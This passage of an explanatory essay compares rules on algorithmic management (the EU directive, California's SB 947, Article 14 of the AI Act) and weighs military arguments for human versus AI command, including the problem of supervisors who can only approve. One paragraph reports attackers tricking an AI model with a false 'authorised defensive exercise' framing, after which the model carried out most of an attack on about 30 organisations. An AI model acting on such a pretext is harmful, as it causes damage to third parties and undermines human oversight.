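Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that 23 countries missed it and that unions fear some countries will weaken existing protections. The four that met it appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ("Only four countries met the deadline to protect food couriers, taxi drivers and parcel carriers") (Haász, 2026). On the day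 of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

In countries that haven't yet passed laws to implement the directive, workers generally can't enforce it against a private platform. They have older rights under European data-protection law, which restricts important decisions made entirely by software.

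### California's second attempt

In 2025, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and required them to notify employees and job applicants when they used AI in employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted by the National Law Review, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that those tools would have included ordinary scheduling software.

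State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in February 2026. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, describes it as a response to Governor Newsom's objections. Newsom signed it on 30 September, along with other AI bills that unions had backed. It takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on such a system, a person must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't confirm the result, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the employee written notice that the system was the main basis for the decision, and employees may ask for a description of the data about them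 that the system used.

| | EU directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | People working through platforms | Employees |
| Dismissal | A human must decide | A human must confirm a result that the employer primarily relied on |
| Challenging the decision | Written reply within two weeks | A human contact, but no guaranteed second review |
| Assigning tasks | Explanation and review on request | Not covered |
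| Position in December 2026 | Four countries met the deadline | Signed, but not yet in force |

An employer cannot avoid the Californian rules just by saying that it relied on the software only a little. Once the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has shown that a system played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, a small sum for a large company, but these officials can also seek punitive damages in court. Workers can complain to the Labor Commissioner, but the law gives them no right to sue on their own.

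An earlier version of the bill also covered the deactivation of workers' accounts, according to an April analysis by the California Senate Labor Committee (2026). The final rules on human checks mention only discipline and dismissal, and they protect only employees. California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the law will probably not help a driver whose app suspends them.

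Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that Annette Bernhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, called the new laws a breakthrough and said employers had until then faced "literally no rules of the road". One of the other laws requires licensed health workers, not AI, to remain the decision makers in clinical settings. This law is closer than SB 947 to the disagreement at the ford because it settles whose judgement prevails during the work.

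SB 947 applies only after someone has decided to punish a worker, when the worker has already followed or refused the order. California's older law on warehouse quotas, passed in 2021, limits the orders themselves. An employer may not enforce a quota that leaves workers no time for breaks, the toilet or safety rules, and must tell workers their quotas in writing. Mara could adopt a similar rule that lets Jonas ignore any direction he can't follow safely, without having to reach her first.

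## Why a human supervisor is usually kept, and the case for AI command

Employment law limits how companies may use software on workers, but it mostly leaves open whether a machine should direct people at all. Military writers have argued about this at length, because a mistaken order in combat can kill the people who follow it. Many want a person in charge, though some expect machines to command soldiers and think this could be right.

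### What twelve military experts wanted

McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, surveyed fellow employees of Sonalysts who had experience of military command and control. The company was designing a simulated task for studying teams of people and AI. Of the 13 employees invited, 12 completed the survey.

The participants rated statements about the agents in the planned simulation. The table combines "agree" with "strongly agree", and does the same for disagreement.

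| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must tell teammates about progress and changes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents must accept guidance from teammates as priorities change | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Agents must be able to adhere to a chain of command | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents must be able to do everything their role normally involves | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| People and agents should have interchangeable roles | 2 | 2 | 8 |

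McCarthy and colleagues didn't ask who should command, so these answers don't establish support for human command. An agent could adhere to a chain of command and still give people orders, as a sergeant does with privates. Rejecting interchangeable roles also leaves open who gets which role.

The participants' written comments are more direct. One wanted a person "in the loop", meaning the agent can't act until someone approves, rather than merely "on the loop", able to step in while the agent acts. This participant thought a human should be involved in any decision that could injure or kill someone. Another wrote that, for legal reasons, an agent would "never be allowed to replace a human in the fire control loop". But a third didn't want the chain of command to constrain agents unless the agents were in fully automatic mode.

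These are the views of 12 people at one company in early 2023. Their caution may reflect long experience of command, but hardly any of them had worked with a synthetic teammate. When asked which autonomous systems they used, five said none, and others named lane-departure warnings, Google Maps and Siri.

### What the rules require

The participant who thought the law kept agents out of fire control was probably overstating US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set one level for every weapon or require a person to approve each shot. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a decision flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits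 on developing autonomous weapons.

The directive also concerns weapons, not orders to one's own side, so an AI that told a squad which building to enter might fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring more of the software that advises and directs people under the same rules.

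On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, so the wording is no longer meant to stand for a decade at a time. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. This is only an early step towards making the provision law.

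Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. These systems include some that assign tasks to workers or evaluate them, but the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for systems such as those that manage workers.

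Article 14 also says that overseers should remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough. In the simulated drone experiment described earlier, the supervisors knew that the drones would be wrong about one time in ten, and many still didn't check.

Neither rule forbids a machine from directing a person. Under Article 14, Mara could let the agent order Jonas back from the ford as long as she could understand the order, cancel it and switch the agent off.

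### Someone has to answer for harm

One reason to keep a human supervisor is so that someone can be held responsible if an agent's order gets a person killed. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) argues that responsibility and accountability come with a commander's authority. Visser would let AI interpret data and propose courses of action, as long as a person keeps the authority to judge and direct. An agent can't be demoted or imprisoned, so on this view a person has to make the decision.

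The best objection is that somebody can answer for a decision without making it. Sparrow and Henschke, two philosophers who defend AI command, expect the law to assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command (*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, 2023). Companies already answer for the software that directs their workers, although no manager approves each instruction.

This objection is convincing about individual orders, but it would be unfair to blame someone who had no say over the agent. The person held accountable for the agent should at least have been able to decide whether to use it, what it may order and when to withdraw it. Accountability is therefore a strong reason to keep a person in charge of how the team uses the agent, but a weaker reason to have that person approve every recall.

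### People know purposes the agent was not given

An agent can collect information faster than a person and still fail to pick out what matters. Visser thinks setting priorities depends on factors such as politics, personalities and international relations, which are hard to reduce to data. In one of Visser's imagined missions, two fighter pilots lose contact with headquarters on their way to a target. Their aircraft's systems assess the threats, but the pilots weigh fuel, danger and the risk to bystanders before deciding to go on.

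Mara may also know that a helicopter with a heat camera will arrive in 20 minutes, which makes a risky crossing pointless, but nobody has told the agent. The formal case for a human veto likewise rests on the person knowing something about the goal that the machine doesn't.

However, this advantage belongs to whoever has been told the purpose, and that isn't necessarily the person at the scene. A junior officer whose radio has failed may know no more about the general's aims than a well-briefed agent. Visser accepts part of this point, since one use Visser suggests for AI is helping units that are cut off from headquarters keep to their commander's intent.

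Mara could tell the agent about the helicopter, but she can't list in advance everything that might matter. The agent could reduce the problem by asking her before it gives an unusual order, though when there is time to ask, that again leaves the decision with her.

### An agent may pursue its task wrongly

An agent that knows its task may still carry it out in a harmful way, for example because it has misjudged its situation. Suppose Mara's team also uses the agent for training exercises, in which Jonas only pretends to cross rivers. If the agent mistakes the real search for another exercise, it may order a crossing that it would otherwise forbid. A gauge reading that doesn't fit the exercise should make the agent stop and ask, but it might treat the reading as part of the exercise.

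Enemies can also mislead an agent. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025 in which attackers tricked an AI model by presenting their operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. In June 2026, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths.

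One objection is that people make terrible mistakes too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws on experience in a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement, but its title shows how badly that judgement can fail. If agents made fewer such mistakes than people, putting a person in charge might make things worse.

A stronger objection is that a supervisor may share the agent's mistake. If a faulty gauge shows the river as low, the agent may order a crossing, and a supervisor who relies on the same gauge will probably approve it. A supervisor can catch the agent's mistake only by having different information or a different way of judging that information. Mara adds little safety unless she can check what the agent's screen shows, for example by ringing the farmer who lives beside the river.

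### Orders need legitimacy

Soldiers obey an officer because they recognise the officer's right to command, and not only because the officer is likely to be correct. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Lushenko and Sparrow, Henschke says that one of the things that interested him about machine command was "what does this mean for legitimacy?"

Sparrow and Henschke consider two philosophical arguments that a machine's orders can't be legitimate. The first comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as tools. A commander can respect soldiers as people with free will even while sending them into danger, but it is hard to see how a machine could. The second comes from the republican tradition, in which people are unfree whenever someone holds arbitrary power over them. Power stops being arbitrary when those who hold it must give reasons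 that take others' interests into account. If a machine can't give and respond to reasons, its power over people is always arbitrary.

Sparrow and Henschke think both arguments have merit, but they point out that human command has the same problems. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and military necessity sometimes requires officers to give orders that the soldiers' own interests couldn't justify. If that is acceptable, the objection to machines needs a further basis. They suspect it is the feeling that humans are valuable in a way machines aren't, and that putting people under a machine seems to express the opposite.

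That feeling probably depends on where the machine's authority comes from. Airline pilots follow a collision-avoidance system without seeming to feel inferior to it. Regulators used a public process to give the system priority for a few seconds at a time, and the pilots trained under that rule. An army that quietly let a targeting program direct its infantry would have a much weaker claim to their obedience, because the soldiers had agreed only to serve under officers.

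The argument about reasons has also changed since 2023, because language models can now explain an order and respond to an objection. Whether this counts as giving reasons in the philosophers' sense is disputed. It matters more to Jonas whether his objection can change the order. Discussing a recall with an agent that can't withdraw it doesn't help him much, so he needs a person or an agent that can.

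### The case for AI command

Sparrow and Henschke's main argument is that machines are better at making decisions than at physical work. Computers already do well at choosing routes, combining reports and ranking targets. Robots still struggle to cross mud and rubble, clear a building, load weapons or service a ship's engine. An army that automates whatever it can will therefore replace the people who make decisions sooner than those who do physical work, and the people who remain will often do physical tasks that an AI has chosen for them.

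Sparrow and Henschke call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body. They chose the name in response to Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None* and compared teams led by people to centaurs, which have a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke think that military planners overlook minotaurs because the most successful military robots fly, so they don't have to climb stairs or pick anything up.

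Their civilian examples are warehouses and trucking, where people already follow instructions from software on what to fetch or where to drive. They say this practice spread in trucking partly because it reduces road deaths. The evidence for that is doubtful, since the study of driving-hours devices described earlier found no fall in crashes at the companies that had to install them.

Sparrow and Henschke expect AI command to come gradually in combat. The US Army has been developing a headset that displays tactical information, and has asked companies about adding an AI "battlefield assistant". At first, the assistant might only mark a figure in a doorway as a threat. But it would draw on drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras, so anyone who ignored it would put the whole squad at risk. In time, they argue, its advice would acquire "the psychological, or even normative and institutional,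 force of orders".

Speed adds to the pressure for AI command, because a side that lets a computer allocate targets will shoot sooner than one that waits for people to discuss them. Sparrow and Henschke cite reports that Ukraine's forces have moved in this direction. They expect that an AI could eventually do a general's job. AI does well at wargames because it can play them over and over, but it is held back by simulations that don't yet represent real weapons, terrain and people accurately enough.

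They also think that AI command may sometimes be morally required, because it could prevent soldiers from shooting their own side, reduce the time they spend exposed to enemy fire, and help the side with a just cause to win. In an invented example, a unit would lose ten soldiers in an operation under a human commander and seven under an AI. If the army insisted on the human commander, three more soldiers would die, and the army would have to justify that choice to their families.

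The argument depends on how many lives are saved in combat, but Sparrow and Henschke offer no measurements. A fair count would have to include both soldiers and civilians, because an AI that identifies targets faster may protect its own side's soldiers while killing more civilians by mistake.

Sparrow and Henschke accept that humans may still have authority over an AI that commands people. Human officers might command an AI squad leader, and elected politicians might set the war aims of an AI general. Whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur can therefore depend on who is counted as part of it. If Mara sets the goal and the agent directs Jonas, Mara leads a centaur, while Jonas is part of a minotaur.

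They also challenge people who accept autonomous weapons but reject AI command. They ask how it can be right for a machine to kill people if it is wrong for one to give a soldier orders. One could answer that an army owes special duties to its own soldiers, but it would be odd if those duties gave them a right not to take orders from a machine while the enemy had no right not to be killed by one.

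### Scharre's case for human-led teams

Scharre accepts that fully autonomous weapons may have some uses, but he argues that in most cases people and machines together will do better than either alone. Machines are faster and can handle more data, while people are better at dealing with the unexpected and making the moral judgements that war requires.

According to Sparrow and Henschke, Scharre's model is C-RAM, a US radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without human supervision, but military doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement so that it doesn't hit friendly aircraft. Scharre thinks other systems should copy this arrangement where possible, but he expects that faster fighting will sometimes leave people able only to intervene, rather than authorise each engagement.

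Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM is really a minotaur because its operator is unlikely to contradict it. This stretches their own idea, because a machine whose operator approves everything effectively controls the gun but directs the operator only to agree. Similarly, soldiers who load a gun that a computer aims may be serving the machine's purposes while taking orders from a human sergeant. Some of Sparrow and Henschke's examples show machines gaining control over weapons rather than authority over people.

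Scharre and Sparrow discussed who is in charge on a US Army War College podcast dated 28 June 2023. They disagree mainly about how hard the decisions are that Scharre wants to leave to people. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting can make these decisions easy. In some battles, every enemy tank or submarine is a legitimate target, and existing AI can tell a tank from a civilian vehicle.

That reply is good for submarines but poor for a city, where a fighter may be surrendering or a truck may be carrying refugees. Still, it means Scharre's argument can't justify human leadership everywhere. His argument supports keeping people in charge of decisions that depend on context, and armies would have to run tests to learn which decisions those are.

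### Whether progress since 2023 strengthens the premise

In 2023, Sparrow and Henschke wrote that AI was better at mental work than robots were at physical work. AI has since improved enormously at mental work. In the cyberattack that Oktenli describes, the attackers used a model to find weaknesses, exploit them and collect passwords, and people stepped in at only a handful of points. The model did not need people to act for it because software can act directly on other software, so the argument for having AI direct people applies only where the work is physical.

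Robots have improved too. Visser reports that in Ukraine a ground robot with a heavy machine gun held back Russian troops for several months. A person operated it remotely, so it was a centaur, a team in which a human directs a machine. Holding a position is also much easier than clearing a house, so this example doesn't refute Sparrow and Henschke's view of which tasks are hard for robots.

The US military is investing heavily in machines under human command. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, it plans to combine its scattered drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command with a four-star headquarters. The command should reach its first operational stage by October 2027. If this investment produces better robots, armies will have fewer physical jobs for people to do at a machine's direction. Sparrow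 and Henschke suggest developing better robots to avoid minotaurs, though they warn that the same software could make AI a better strategist.

So progress has strengthened the claim that AI can do difficult mental work more than the claim that it can command people, which also requires keeping track of them over weeks or months. The AI managers of the shop and café described earlier could set up a business, but one forgot its own attendance policy and the other ordered eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Newer models may do better, but an army will learn more about whether an AI can lead a squad from months of exercises with real soldiers than from the AI's hacking results.

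### When a supervisor can only say yes

Human supervision is only nominal, and achieves little, if the person in charge can't judge what they are approving. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

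Supervision becomes nominal when an AI proposes actions faster than a person can check them. If an AI proposes an action every 20 seconds and a proper check takes two minutes, one supervisor can check only 30 of the 180 proposals made in an hour. If nine of the 180 are wrong and the supervisor chooses at random which to check, they will catch one or two of the nine on average. The other wrong actions will go ahead with the supervisor's approval, however conscientious the supervisor is. Six supervisors could check every proposal, but only if every action could wait two minutes.

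David Woods, who criticised the levels of automation, describes a related problem called the responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person has to answer for the outcome but lacks the authority to change it. Nominal supervisors are in much the same position even if the rules give them full authority. They don't have the time or information to use it, so their responsibility exceeds their ability, in the terms used at the start. Oktenli writes that the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision".

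A supervisor who can't keep up with the pace of work can be worse than none. Everyone else may relax because a person is checking. After an accident, the blame goes to the person who approved the decision, and the company or army that chose the impossible pace may escape it.

Oktenli points out that checking actions one at a time can also miss a dangerous sequence. The agent on the hillside might ask Mara to approve moving Jonas one field closer to the river, and then another. Each move looks harmless, so she may not notice the danger until he is at the ford.

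Oktenli proposes building the commander's authority into the equipment. A mechanism outside the AI, which persuasion could not influence, would determine whether each action is permitted. The AI could collect data or reposition itself freely, but a strike that might do irreversible harm would have to wait for a person's approval. If nobody authorised the strike in time, the system would abort it.

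This would solve much of the problem for strikes, where doing nothing is usually safer than doing something wrong. It would work badly for a ship under missile attack, where waiting for approval could sink it. A better general rule is to default to whichever choice the team could recover from. At the ford, the recall should therefore go ahead if Mara doesn't answer in time.

Oktenli's mechanism also can't ensure that the supervisor decides well. A person who has 30 seconds to authorise a strike based on the AI's own summary may press the button as automatically as before. The team would have to measure this, for example by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows is wrong and recording whether the supervisor rejects it.

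A supervisor who properly checks every order an AI gives may still leave a larger decision to the AI. If a city let an AI direct all its ambulances, each order might be sensible in itself, but together the orders would determine which neighbourhoods got help first. The city's voters and officials should make that decision.

### One named supervisor

A supervisor may help partly because everyone knows who the supervisor is. In the office teams described at the start, requests for help went unanswered because people assumed someone else was dealing with them. The same could happen with safety, so having more people watch an agent may not make a team safer.

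If Mara had a second coordinator with her on the road, each might assume the other was checking the agent's orders. They should agree before the search starts which of them will check them, and that person should have few enough other jobs to read each order before Jonas acts on it.
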